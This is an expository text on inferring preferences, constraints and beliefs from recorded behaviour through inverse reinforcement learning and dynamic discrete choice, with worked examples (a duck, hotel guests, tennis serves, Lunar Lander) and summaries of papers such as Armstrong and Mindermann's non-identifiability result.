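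An observer can sometimes tell from a record that an assumed $p$ is wrong. Suppose the duck also crosses from a second jetty, and from there it lands at A 60% of the time and at B 40%. The banks are the same, so its preference must be the same from both jetties. But if the wind is even at both, the ratio $z(A)/z(B)$ is 9 from the first jetty and 1.5 from the second, which is a contradiction. The wind could be even at the first jetty and favor B by 6 to 1 at the second, in which case the ratio is 9. It could also be even at the second and favor A by 6 to 1 at the first, in which case the ratio is 1.5. The observer now knows that an assumption about the wind was false, but still doesn't know how much the duck prefers A.

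The demonstrator's attitude to risk is another unknown. In *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012), the same formula gives the next-state probabilities for risk-averse and risk-seeking agents. The attitude matters when the observer works back from $v$ to the cost of a single state. If the wind is even and B is worse than A by 2.2, a risk-neutral duck on the jetty faces a future cost of 0.59 (counting A as zero). At one level of risk aversion in their model, the future cost is the plain average under the passive dynamics, which is 1.10. The two assumptions therefore give the jetty itself costs that differ by 0.51 from the same record.

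### When the count is zero

Suppose the duck lands on bank A on all 300 recorded mornings. An observer who rejects any explanation that gives such a record less than a 5% chance can conclude that the duck lands on B on at most about 1% of mornings, so the odds in favor of A are at least 99 to 1. What follows about its preference depends on the wind:

| Odds at which the wind alone favors A | What 300 landings without B imply |
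|---|---|
| Even | B is worse by at least 4.6 |
| 99 to 1 | B is not better than A |
| 9,999 to 1 | B may be better by up to 4.6 |
| The wind never leads to B | Nothing |

A demonstrator's absence from a state is evidence of dislike only to the extent that it would otherwise have visited that state. Absences also give only a lower bound on the dislike, so no number of mornings without a landing on B can show that the duck dislikes B only slightly.

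The same thing happens in OptV. If no recorded move ends in a state, its $v$ drops out of the first sum in $L(v)$. If the passive dynamics sometimes lead to that state from a recorded starting point, raising its $v$ always lowers the second sum, so the estimate grows without bound. If they never lead there, its $v$ doesn't appear in the function. Only the assumed $p$ determines whether the observer judges the state infinitely bad or learns nothing about it. Todorov left such states blank when he inferred the costs for a simulated car on a hill from its recorded moves.

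An observer who finds that a next state has zero probability can't tell whether the demonstrator avoided it or couldn't reach it. The next-state probability is proportional to $p\,z$, where $p$ is zero if the transition is physically impossible and $z$ is zero if the next state has infinite cost. *Jump Operator Planning* (Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate, 2020) represents obstacles by giving them infinite cost, and points out that the resulting zeros in effect edit the transition structure, which is convenient when designing an agent.

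### Inferring constraints

Some researchers study the states a demonstrator never visits by assuming they know its goal and asking what must be stopping it from taking the obvious route. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a constraint as behavior that a general model allows but that is prohibited or infeasible in the system at hand. In their example, a general model of cars might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s², but the law may forbid more than 100 km/h on a particular road, and a particular engine may not manage more than 4 m/s².

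Their method represents both limits by deleting states and actions from the model. It can therefore find where the demonstrator doesn't go, but not whether the reason is a rule or an inability. A stronger engine would remove the limit on acceleration but not the speed limit, and the deleted entries don't record this difference.

The method works as follows:

1. The observer starts with a model of the states, actions, dynamics and reward, leaving out the unknown constraints.
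2. In this model, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The observer works out how often an unconstrained demonstrator would pass through each state, take each action or meet each feature of the environment.
3. The observer discards every candidate constraint that would forbid something the demonstrator actually did.
4. Among the rest, the observer adds the constraint that forbids the largest share of the expected paths.
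5. The observer recalculates the expected paths and repeats the procedure until the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a set threshold.

If a constraint removes a share $m$ of the expected paths, each remaining path becomes $1/(1-m)$ times as probable. Suppose an unconstrained walker would cross a certain hall on 60% of trips, and 20 recorded trips all go around it. Forbidding the hall makes each of these trips 2.5 times as probable, and the 20 together about 90 million times as probable. If the trips also avoid a side room that the walker would visit only 1% of the time, forbidding that room makes the whole record just 1.2 times as probable, so there is little reason to add this constraint.

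The method needs a threshold because maximizing likelihood alone would forbid everything that isn't in the record. A constraint that removes a fraction $m$ of the paths the model still expects raises the log-likelihood by $-\log(1-m)$ per path. Scobee and Sastry prefer a threshold of 0.1 on this gain, so a constraint must remove at least 9.5% of those paths. This excludes most gaps that arise by chance, but the method also misses real constraints on things the demonstrator would seldom do anyway.

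Both effects appeared in the tests. The first test used a 9-by-9 grid in which simulated agents tried to take a short path from one bottom corner to the other. With 100 demonstrations, the method correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the bottom right corner would hardly ever make that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the method fitted the demonstrations closely but inferred many constraints that didn't exist.

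In the second test, 16 volunteers walked across a floor with an obstacle in the middle. Scobee and Sastry had first estimated a reward from people who crossed the same floor without the obstacle. They then divided the floor into one-foot squares and looked for squares that the volunteers avoided. The method correctly placed an obstacle in the center, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three that were free. The comparison with the empty floor is sensible because it gives the observer a reason to believe that the reward stayed the same. But the volunteers would have left a similar record if the obstacle had been spilled paint, which they could have walked through.

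This approach requires knowing both the reward and the dynamics. If the observer also had to infer the reward, a low reward in the center of the floor would explain the detours just as well as a constraint. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) write in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that it is difficult to tell whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, maximizing a reward or doing both, and for simplicity they take the reward as given.

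Even when the reward is known, the observed path rarely determines the constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows a demonstrator taking a detour across a grid, with three different forbidden regions that explain the path equally well. The usual remedy is to choose the smallest region that accounts for the detour. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a path around a barrier gives no evidence about whether the states behind it are also forbidden.

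### Forbidden or only costly

An observer who finds that the demonstrator never visits a state can describe this as a constraint or as a penalty. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the two differ. The shortest path to a goal runs through a certain state and is worth 10, while the next shortest avoids that state and is worth 9. The demonstrator always takes the second path. The state may be forbidden, or it may carry a penalty greater than 1. The first two rows below follow their example with a penalty of 1.5, and the third adds a change in the dynamics, with staying at home worth 0.

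| Situation | Shortest path, before any penalty | Detour | Choice if the state is forbidden | Choice if the state costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 10 | 9 | Detour | Detour |
| Detour worth less | 10 | 8 | Detour | Shortest path |
| Detour closed | 10 | none | Stays at home | Shortest path |

The table assumes a strictly optimal demonstrator. A soft-optimal one with $\lambda = 1$ and a penalty of 1.5 would take the shortest path on 38% of trips, so 20 detours in a row would be strong evidence against a penalty that small. By the same 5% standard as before, the penalty must be at least 2.8. The record still sets no upper limit, since a penalty of 6 would produce 20 detours in a row 87% of the time. More data can therefore rule out mild dislike without distinguishing strong dislike from prohibition.

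The two descriptions can agree so well in one setting because a limit can have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose a driver wants to arrive quickly but may use no more than three units of energy per trip on average. Gaurav and colleagues call this a soft constraint, because single trips may exceed the limit. Optimization theory gives a penalty per unit of energy that would lead a driver without any limit to make the same trips. This penalty depends on the terrain as well as the driver. It is close to zero in flat country, where the limit hardly matters, and high in the mountains, where the limit forces the driver to slow down. An observer who learned the penalty in flat country and applied it in the mountains would predict far too much energy use.

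Rules and physical limits are usually better described as constraints than as penalties, because they hold however large the reward is. Gaurav and colleagues add that constraints are often easier for people to interpret and express safety requirements more strictly than rewards can. A penalty is better for a demonstrator who would make an exception for a good enough reason. If the woman avoids a colleague's room but would go in to collect a large bonus, a constraint wrongly predicts that she will leave the money there.

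Penalties are also easier to learn than constraints. Liu and colleagues describe work from 2024 that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to recover a single reward that includes the penalty, without learning a separate constraint. This made learning more stable, but a penalty learned in one environment may be too weak in another. Converting the penalty back into a constraint would require the right penalty weight, and finding it amounts to solving the constrained problem that the method was meant to avoid.

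Success at copying the demonstrator doesn't settle the choice either. The method of Gaurav and colleagues alternates between finding the best policy under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint so that the policies found so far violate it while the demonstrator's behavior still satisfies it. They prove that an idealized version ends with a policy that generates the same paths as the demonstrator, provided that only one policy achieves the demonstrator's total reward. They explain that everything except the demonstrator's behavior eventually becomes infeasible. A constraint that forbids everything else will reproduce the record perfectly, but it may still be wrong about most of the places that the demonstrator never had a reason to visit.

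### Accessibility and preference in ecology

Ecologists face the same difficulty when they study which habitats an animal prefers. A tracking collar records where a deer is every few hours. The share of positions in each habitat measures use, which depends on both the deer's preference and how easily it can get to the habitat. To estimate preference, ecologists compare use with availability, an estimate of where the deer would be if it had no preference. Their estimate of preference therefore depends on how they model availability.

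One way is to treat all the land in the animal's home range as equally available. Another, step-selection analysis, takes one movement at a time. For each recorded step, the analyst draws random steps from the same starting point, with realistic lengths and turning angles, and compares the places where they end with the place where the deer went. The underlying model is

$$P(s' \mid s) = \frac{k(s' \mid s)\,w(s')}{\sum_{s''} k(s'' \mid s)\,w(s'')},$$

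where $k$ describes how the animal would move if all habitats were alike and $w$ is the strength of its selection for the habitat at the end of the step. This is Todorov's formula with $k$ as the passive dynamics and $w$ as the desirability, although ecologists usually read $w$ as the attraction of the habitat itself and not as the value of everything that follows.

The choice of method can change the conclusion. Suppose a deer's range is half forest and half meadow, and its collar places it in the forest 90% of the time. A comparison with the whole range shows that it selects forest over meadow by 9 to 1. But if the deer sleeps in the middle of a large wood, 90% of the random steps from its recorded positions might also end in forest, and the step-by-step comparison would show no preference. Neither result is simply correct. The deer may have chosen to sleep in the wood because it likes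 forest, and the step-by-step comparison leaves out that earlier choice because it takes each starting point as given.

Barriers are a problem for both methods. If the deer can't cross a river, an analyst who counts the far bank as available will conclude that the deer dislikes the land there. Excluding the far bank avoids this mistake, but the analyst still can't tell from the track whether the deer would graze there if it had a bridge.

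It is also hard to estimate $k$ from the same track used to estimate $w$. A deer takes short steps where it stops to eat, so its step lengths partly reflect its preferences. Analysts can estimate movement and selection together, but they have to assume how each depends on the terrain. If the best food always grows in the thickest brush, analysts can't tell from the positions alone whether the deer is moving slowly because it is eating or because the brush is in its way.

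## Can a mistaken belief about the world be told from an unusual goal?

The canoeist knew the current and the duck knew the wind, but a demonstrator can also be wrong about what its actions will do. This creates another problem, which recording every action does not solve.

Suppose new hotel guests each come once to a fork in a corridor. The left door always opens and leads to a lounge, which is worth 3 to them. The right door leads to a library. Being stuck outside a door that won't open is worth 0. The guests are identical and soft-optimal with $\lambda = 1$, and a log of their positions shows that 90% end up in the lounge and 10% in the library.

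If the guests know that both doors always open, the log of the odds is the difference in worth between the rooms. Since $\log 9 = 2.2$, the library is worth 2.2 less than the lounge, or 0.8. But if they wrongly believe that the library door opens only one time in five, 0.8 is the worth of trying the door. The library itself is then worth five times as much, or 4.0, which is more than the lounge.

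The library door may in fact open only one time in five, and guests who fail to get in may go to the lounge instead. If half the guests try each door, 10% end up in the library, which matches the log. Guests who know this and still try both doors equally often must find them equally good. Since a failed try now leads to the lounge, which is worth 3, the library must also be worth 3.

| Explanation | Guests who try the library door | Worth of the library | Guests in the library once the door always opens and a sign says so |
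|---|---|---|---|
| Not keen on the library | 10% | 0.8 | 10% |
| Wrongly think the door sticks | 10% | 4.0 | 73% |
| Door really sticks | 50% | 3 | 50% |

Recorded actions would rule out only the explanation that the door really sticks, because if it did, half the guests would be trying it. Guests who aren't keen and guests who are mistaken would still look alike, as the visitors did in the earlier door example.

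The choice of one in five was arbitrary, because the record fits any believed chance that gives 0.8 when multiplied by the library's value. Guests who give the door an even chance value the library at 1.6, and guests who give it one chance in ten value it at 8. Guests prefer the lounge to the library if they put the chance above 27%, and the reverse if they put it lower.

Their beliefs about failure matter too. If they think the door opens one time in five and a failed try leads to the lounge, trying the door looks almost safe. The library would then have to be worth −8 to keep 90% of them away.

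### Assuming that beliefs are correct

Economists have studied this problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice, which uses the same decision model to estimate people's preferences from their recorded choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and count the unknowns. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the recorded choices supply $|S|(|A|-1)$ free probabilities. The discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs together contain

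$$1 + |S|(|A|-1) + |S|^2|A|$$

unknown numbers. With ten states and four actions, that makes 431 unknowns and 30 knowns. Of the unknowns, 400 are beliefs. (Each set of believed probabilities must sum to 1, which lowers the total to 391.)

The usual way to close most of this gap is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what follows from their actions match the actual probabilities. An observer with enough data can then estimate those probabilities from the recorded moves and treat the beliefs as known. In the hotel example, an observer who makes this assumption would conclude that the guests aren't keen on the library and predict that a sign on the door would change nothing.

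Some newer methods learn directly from recorded transitions instead of estimating the transition probabilities. They still assume, less visibly, that the demonstrator's expectations were correct, because otherwise the average over what happened would differ from what the demonstrator expected.

Rational expectations are more plausible when people have had a chance to learn. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, recount an argument by the economist Charles Manski that people could form correct expectations by learning from an earlier generation. This fails if conditions have changed since then or if people can't see everything that happened to their predecessors. A commuter's beliefs about traffic on her usual road are probably close to the truth, but a first-time hotel guest has had no chance to learn about the door.

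An and colleagues cite a survey in which beliefs about survival differed substantially from official life tables. These errors led young people to save 30% too little and retirees to spend their savings 15% more slowly. An observer who assumed the young people's beliefs were correct might attribute their low savings to impatience.

The smokers in one study resemble the hotel guests who want to visit the library but think the door sticks. *Dynamic Implications of Subjective Expectations* (Wang, 2014) modelled smokers using their own estimates of their chances of survival instead of estimates from mortality data. Health and smoking affected survival less in the smokers' estimates than in the mortality data. With the smokers' own beliefs, the model implied that they cared more about their health and looked further ahead than a model with rational expectations did.

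### When the goal is known

An observer who knows the goal can instead infer the belief from behavior. If we know that the library is worth 4 to the guests and only 10% try the door, they must believe that it opens one time in five. Several algorithms use the same idea to estimate internal dynamics.

Professional tennis offers a real case, because it seems safe to assume that the server wants to win. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, used volunteers' records of whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body. The state in their model includes the score, whether it is a first or second serve, and where the previous two first serves went. In each state, the server needs to know the chance that a serve in each direction lands in, and the chance of winning the rally if it does.

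Top tennis players vary the direction of their serves. A server who cares only about winning and seldom chooses at random will vary direction only if all three directions seem about equally good. Anderson and colleagues used the outcomes to estimate the actual chances of winning with each direction, and found that the directions were not equally good for most of the elite players they studied. By their estimates, Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing directions better, if Djokovic didn't adapt.

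Anderson and colleagues then asked which beliefs about these chances would make the players' actual choices close to optimal. The estimated beliefs differed from the actual chances, and random deviations from the best choice had little effect. They conclude that the players go wrong mainly by misjudging their own and their opponents' strengths, not by optimizing badly.

This conclusion depends not only on the assumption that players want to win but also on how far ahead they plan, which Anderson and colleagues had to infer from the same data. They compared servers who try to win the whole service game, the current point or just the current serve. Across ten pairings of elite players, the best model by a standard criterion was planning for the point in four, for the serve in three and for the game in one. In the other two, it was a flexible description of the choices that doesn't assume optimizing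 at all. The whole-game model usually failed because it required servers to be too pessimistic about their chances, so the estimated beliefs depend on the assumption about planning.

Researchers also disagree about whether players are making a mistake at all. Anderson and colleagues mention an earlier study of nearly 500,000 serves, which found that serves to the left and right were equally likely to win. They attribute their different result to more powerful tests, which include serves to the body and follow the whole service game. Under their assumptions, a player who enjoyed hitting aces for their own sake would look like one who overrates his wide serve.

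### Estimating beliefs and preferences together

An observer who knows neither the goal nor the beliefs can still learn about both by watching how choices respond to a known change in reward. Suppose the hotel library serves tea on Sundays, and everyone knows that the tea is worth 2 to those who get in. If the guests know that the door opens, the share who try it rises from 10% to 45%. If they think it opens one time in five, the tea adds only 0.4 to the value of trying, and the share rises to 14%. The observer can infer the guests' belief from the size of the rise, then use that belief to infer how much they value the library.

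An and colleagues use variation of this kind without needing to know the size of the change in advance. They consider people with a limited horizon, such as workers approaching retirement, whose choices change because less and less future remains. With $\lambda = 1$, the log odds between two actions $i$ and $k$ at time $t$ are

$$\log\frac{\pi_t(i \mid s)}{\pi_t(k \mid s)} = r(s,i) - r(s,k) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[\hat T(s' \mid s,i) - \hat T(s' \mid s,k)\big]\, V_{t+1}(s').$$

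If rewards and beliefs stay the same, subtracting one period's version of this equation from the next period's removes the rewards. The result links changes in the choices to the beliefs and to changes in $V$. $V$ is also unknown, but the model relates it to the beliefs and the observed choices, and with enough periods an observer can solve for the beliefs and then for the rewards.

The result has several conditions:

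- The record includes the actions.
- Beliefs don't change over time, so nobody learns from experience.
- The observer already knows the beliefs about one action in at least one state.
- The observer fixes the reward of one action, usually at zero, in every state.

The observer must also know the distribution of the random bonuses, and the beliefs about different actions must differ enough. With $J$ states, the method needs $2J$ consecutive periods of data, or $J+1$ if the observer knows the beliefs about one action in every state. If the horizon is unlimited and choices don't change with time, the observer needs another variable that affects people's reward linearly and whose changes over time they predict correctly.

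An and colleagues applied the method to American survey data on whether married women worked, dividing household income into low, medium and high. The estimated beliefs overstated the chance that income would rise from a low level and the chance that it would fall from a high one. With correct beliefs, women in low- and medium-income households would have worked more, and those in high-income households less.

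These beliefs are inferred from the women's choices using the model, not taken from interviews. They also depend on the assumption that one action's reward is zero. Rawat and Rust warn that when such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit the observed choices perfectly and still mispredict what people would do in new circumstances.

### Bets and state-dependent utility

Measuring people's beliefs by offering them bets has the same problem as the library door, because what a person will pay for a bet depends both on how likely she thinks an outcome is and on how much she would value the money if it happened.

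Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralyzed and may recover within a year. Money is worth more to her if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together. Economists call this state-dependent utility. Suppose she is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money were worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. If it is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, the same indifference implies that she thinks his chance is 82%. If it is worth nine times as much, she must think his chance is 50%.

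In general, her choices depend only on the believed probability of each outcome, $\mu(s)$, multiplied by her utility in that outcome, $u_s$. Any other beliefs $\tilde\mu$ that rule nothing out lead to the same choices if her utilities are

$$\tilde u_s = \frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde \mu(s)}\, u_s,$$

because the products are unchanged. So even a complete list of her choices among bets wouldn't reveal her beliefs. Leonard Savage, who founded the modern theory of subjective probability, admitted in a letter that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

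Tsakas adds a second uncertain event, a proxy, that is related to the first but that the person betting doesn't care about in itself. In his example, a husband takes part in a drug trial, and his wife knows that he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which one he took. Bets on the drug that pay only if he recovers, or only if he doesn't, therefore measure a belief without interference from her feelings about his health.

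Suppose the bets show that she would think it 60% likely that he had taken the drug if he recovered, and 20% likely if he didn't. Let $x$ be her overall belief that he will recover. Since the chance of the drug is one half,

$$0.5 = 0.6x + 0.2(1 - x),$$

which gives $x = 0.75$. Bayes' rule then gives her belief that he would recover on the placebo, 60%, which is also what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial. If she thought the drug useless, both bets would show 50% and the equation would hold for every $x$, so the proxy has to be informative.

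Tsakas acknowledges that this replaces one assumption with another. The new assumption is that the wife doesn't care about the drug itself, which would be false if the drug had lasting side effects. This is much easier to defend than assuming that she doesn't care whether her husband recovers. But the method requires someone to offer her the bets, so it can't be used on an existing log of positions.

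### When the demonstrator knew more

The demonstrator may also have known something that the observer doesn't. Suppose the hotel library is open one evening in ten and a lamp over the door shows when, but the log doesn't include the lamp. If the guests prefer the library and always choose the better room open to them, they go there whenever the lamp is lit. Overall, one guest in ten tries the library door and gets in, so the recorded actions would look the same as if the guests weren't keen on the library.

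*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, an observer might conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. It is just as plausible that the doctors were always right and could see something missing from the data.

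The economists' model already includes a random bonus on each option that only the agent sees. But it usually assumes the bonuses are drawn anew at every step. A patient's blood pressure persists from one decision to the next, so treating it as new noise each time would miss that persistence.

Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are near-optimal and ask how much information must be missing for that to be true. Their method first fits a single reward to all patients in the ordinary way. It then holds that reward fixed and adds a separate adjustment for each patient, making the adjustments as small as possible while still explaining the doctors' choices. Large adjustments suggest that important information is missing but don't identify it. In their tests, the adjustments grew as the researchers removed more information.

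However, the adjustments change the reward, so a doctor who saw low blood pressure and a doctor who simply liked treatment A for that patient would receive the same adjustment. It is reasonable to attribute the adjustment to missing information because the doctors are assumed to be experts with a shared goal.

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, point out that analysts of travel data don't observe which routes a traveler considered, and that a flexible reward can absorb the effect of options that weren't available. If drivers never use a new bridge because they haven't heard of it, the fitted reward may indicate that they dislike bridges.

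### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that the problem arises in a general setting in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behavior and includes any false beliefs and poor reasoning. The pair $(p, R)$ explains a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume the observer knows the policy completely, so more data would not remove the difficulty.

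For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. This would matter little if such planners were so contrived that a preference for simple explanations would rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, written $K$, and consider three explanations that nobody would take seriously:

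- The agent wants nothing and simply follows $\pi$.
- The agent gets a reward for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program for any of these needs only a program for $\pi$ and a few fixed lines. But any explanation $(p, R)$ that fits also yields a program for $\pi$, because one can run the planner on the reward. If $(p_0, R_0)$ is one of the three, then

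$$K(p_0, R_0) \le K(\pi) + c_1 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2,$$

where the constants don't depend on the policy. So the true explanation can be simpler than the absurd ones by a fixed amount at most. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a full proof, that the true explanation of a human being is probably much more complex than these three.

We can't even use simplicity to tell whether the agent wants something or wants to avoid it. If a planner and reward fit the behavior, we can reverse the reward's sign and have the planner reverse it back before using it. The new pair produces the same behavior, and its program is only a few lines longer.

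A false belief can make an agent act much as if it were pursuing the opposite of what it wants. If the hotel guests think the left door leads to the library and the right door to the lounge, then the 90% who go left are trying to reach the library. If the lounge is still worth 3, the library must be worth 5.2.

The size of the constants depends on the programming language, so a suitable language might make sensible planners short to write and absurd ones long. But choosing that language would require deciding beforehand what a sensible planner looks like, and the appeal to simplicity was supposed to avoid that decision.

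### What assumptions can recover

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the agent's reward or rationality that don't follow from its behavior. Rational expectations can serve as one, and so can the assumptions that tennis players want to win and that doctors are experts. People attribute beliefs and desires to each other all the time, so they presumably rely on such assumptions too. The theorem shows only that behavior and a preference for simplicity aren't enough on their own to justify these inferences.

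Another reply is that agents face many tasks, and their goals or ways of reasoning carry over between tasks. Suppose the same hotel has another corridor where the lounge and library both have open glass doors. If 73% of guests choose the library there, they were mistaken about the sticking door. If 10% do, they weren't keen on the library.

This works because the observer assumes that the guests value the rooms equally in both corridors and understand an open door. Without those assumptions, the observer could treat the two corridors as one large task, and the theorem would apply again. More tasks help by making the record harder to fit with a restricted set of planners, so the benefit depends largely on that restriction.

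Partial identification is a more modest approach in which the observer keeps every explanation that fits and looks for predictions they all share. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that some predictions about changed circumstances hold even when the reward and beliefs remain uncertain. In the hotel example, suppose that recorded actions have ruled out the possibility that the library door really sticks, and that the observer knows everything except how much the library is worth to the guests and what they believe about its door.

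| Change at the hotel | Guests who would then choose the library |
|---|---|
| The lounge becomes worth 1 more | 4% |
| The library serves tea worth 2 | 10% to 45% |
| A sign convinces guests that the library door always opens | 10% to nearly 100% |

Improving the lounge has the same effect whatever the guests believe about the other door, because the record already determines how much trying that door is worth to them. The effect of the tea depends on how likely they think they are to get in. The sign can only raise their estimate of that chance, so it can't reduce the share below 10%. But if they had thought the door almost never opened, the library must be worth so much to them that nearly all of them would now go there.

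## How have mistaken models of the world been recovered from behavior?

If an observer knows what people want, their odd choices are evidence of what they believe, as the serves of elite tennis players were. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) turned this idea into a general algorithm in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. One use they had in mind was remote control, where a person steering a robot arm may know exactly where the hand should go but misjudge how it will respond to the joystick.

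The algorithm first estimates a person's beliefs about the dynamics from tasks whose goals the observer knows. It then holds those beliefs fixed and infers the person's goals in other tasks. The beliefs must stay the same throughout, so the person can't still be learning, and the observer must know the true dynamics.

### Inverse soft Q-learning

Counting what followed each recorded action reveals the true dynamics but not the person's internal dynamics, because the person may have expected outcomes that never happened. Those expectations affect only which actions the person chose.

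Reddy and colleagues assume that the person chooses soft-optimally with $\lambda = 1$. In task $i$, the earlier formula for the value of an action becomes

$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big].$$

This is a Bellman equation, which defines a value in terms of the values that come next. Each task has its own reward $R_i$, which the observer knows, and so its own $Q_i$. The internal dynamics $\hat T$ are the same in all tasks.

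Inverse soft Q-learning searches for the $\hat T$ that makes the recorded actions as likely as possible. It requires each $Q_i$ to satisfy the Bellman equation with known rewards, so $Q_i$ can change only if $\hat T$ does. Without this constraint, the observer could pick any $Q_i$ that made the actions likely, and would learn nothing about the demonstrator's beliefs.

The algorithm doesn't solve the equation exactly for every candidate $\hat T$. It adjusts $Q_i$ and $\hat T$ together and adds a penalty when they disagree. If $\delta_i(s,a)$ is the left side of the equation minus the right side, the algorithm minimizes

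$$-\sum_i \sum_{\text{recorded } (s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2.$$

The first part is small when the recorded actions are probable, and the second is small when the values obey the Bellman equation. The number $\rho$ sets how much a violation of the equation counts. When the states are continuous, the algorithm can't check the equation at all of them, so it checks a sample that a random policy visited. It also assumes the person expects one definite outcome from each action.

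### Why one task is not enough

Suppose first-time hotel guests each take one ride in a lift with three unlabeled buttons. The floors are the lobby, the pool and the restaurant, and all the guests have the same beliefs about which button leads where. The observer knows that the guests want to swim, and that they value the pool at 3 and the other floors at 0. Of the guests, 91% press the top button and 4.5% press each of the others.

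The log odds of the top button against either of the others are 3, so the guests must be sure that the top button leads to the pool and the others don't. But their rides don't show which of the other two they think leads to the restaurant. They may even think both lead to the lobby.

Suppose the observer also watches guests who want dinner, for whom only the restaurant is worth 3. If they press the middle button on 91% of rides, they believe it leads to the restaurant. They must then believe the bottom button leads to the lobby, because they have ruled out the other floors.

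Reddy and colleagues warn that, with a single task, the algorithm may infer internal dynamics in which every action leads to the best next state for that task. Taken literally, this would make all the buttons equally good, so it would not explain why the guests usually press the top one. But a model in which the button they usually press leads straight to their goal would fit their behavior well, and it could be badly wrong about any other goal.

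Even several tasks may not fully determine a demonstrator's beliefs when those beliefs are vaguer. Guests who give the top button a 50% chance of reaching the pool and the others 30% press each button just as often as guests who put the chances at 70% and 50%, because only the difference affects a single choice. In a longer task, the level can matter too, because it changes how good the state where the choice is made seems, which affects the earlier choices that lead there.

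Reddy and colleagues also propose a second remedy, which limits the believed outcomes to those that the person could really bring about from the same state:

$$\hat T(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{b} f(b \mid s,a)\, T(s' \mid s,b).$$

Here $f(b \mid s,a)$ is the probability that a person who takes action $a$ in state $s$ expects it to do what action $b$ really does. On a grid of 49 squares with four actions, describing beliefs this way leaves 588 free numbers, compared with 9,408 in an unrestricted table.

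The restriction works for someone who has mixed up the controls, but not for someone who expects an outcome that no action can produce. For example, a woman who pushes a bolted door because she thinks it is unbolted expects to end up inside. No real action would get her inside, so the restriction rules out the correct explanation of her behavior.

### Tests on simulated users

Reddy and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated users, whose beliefs they could set. Each user tried to reach a target on a 7-by-7 grid, using four buttons to move up, down, left or right. Any square could be the target. One user mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, while another mixed them up differently in different parts of the grid.

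With 1,000 demonstrations per task, the estimated beliefs became more accurate as the number of training tasks grew. The beliefs of the user with the consistent mix-up were much easier to learn than the other user's. Restricting the believed outcomes to reachable ones helped with the consistent user but had mixed effects with the other.

A standard method of inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn the reward when it was run on the assumption that a user with mixed-up buttons knew the controls, but it learned accurate rewards when it used the user's estimated beliefs about the controls.

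In a second test, a simulated user pressed arrow keys to move a point mass across a square to a target. Each press added 0.01 to the velocity, and the mass kept moving, but the user believed that each press shifted the mass by 0.01 and that it then stopped by itself. A classic psychological study found that real people also tend to ignore or underestimate inertia.

The user believed that there was no inertia and that each key changed position directly, and so swung back and forth around the target or flew out of the square. The algorithm recovered this mistake from 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 targets. It estimated that the user believed the coefficient for inertia was 0 and the direct effect of a key on position was 1, while the true values are 1 and 0.

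### Twelve people and a lunar lander

In the next test, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, which made nine tasks with known goals. Each person played 45 rounds with computer assistance and 45 without.

Reddy and colleagues represented the players' beliefs by drawing 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters and estimating how much weight the players gave to each setting. Game speed mattered much more than the other parameters. The players' actions made the most sense for a game slower than the real one.

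Nobody knew what the players really believed, so Reddy and colleagues tested their estimate of those beliefs by using it to help the players. For each key press, a program worked out where the craft would have gone in the slower game, then carried out the real action that came closest to that result.

With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often ($p < 0.0001$ for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also switched between thrusters faster, making 84 actions per minute instead of 18, and the craft's average speed fell by 30%.

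The fitted model was useful, but the players may not have had a false belief about speed. Someone who understands the physics but can't react fast enough would also play as if the game were slower, and would benefit from the same kind of help. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because planning with the real dynamics takes too much computation.

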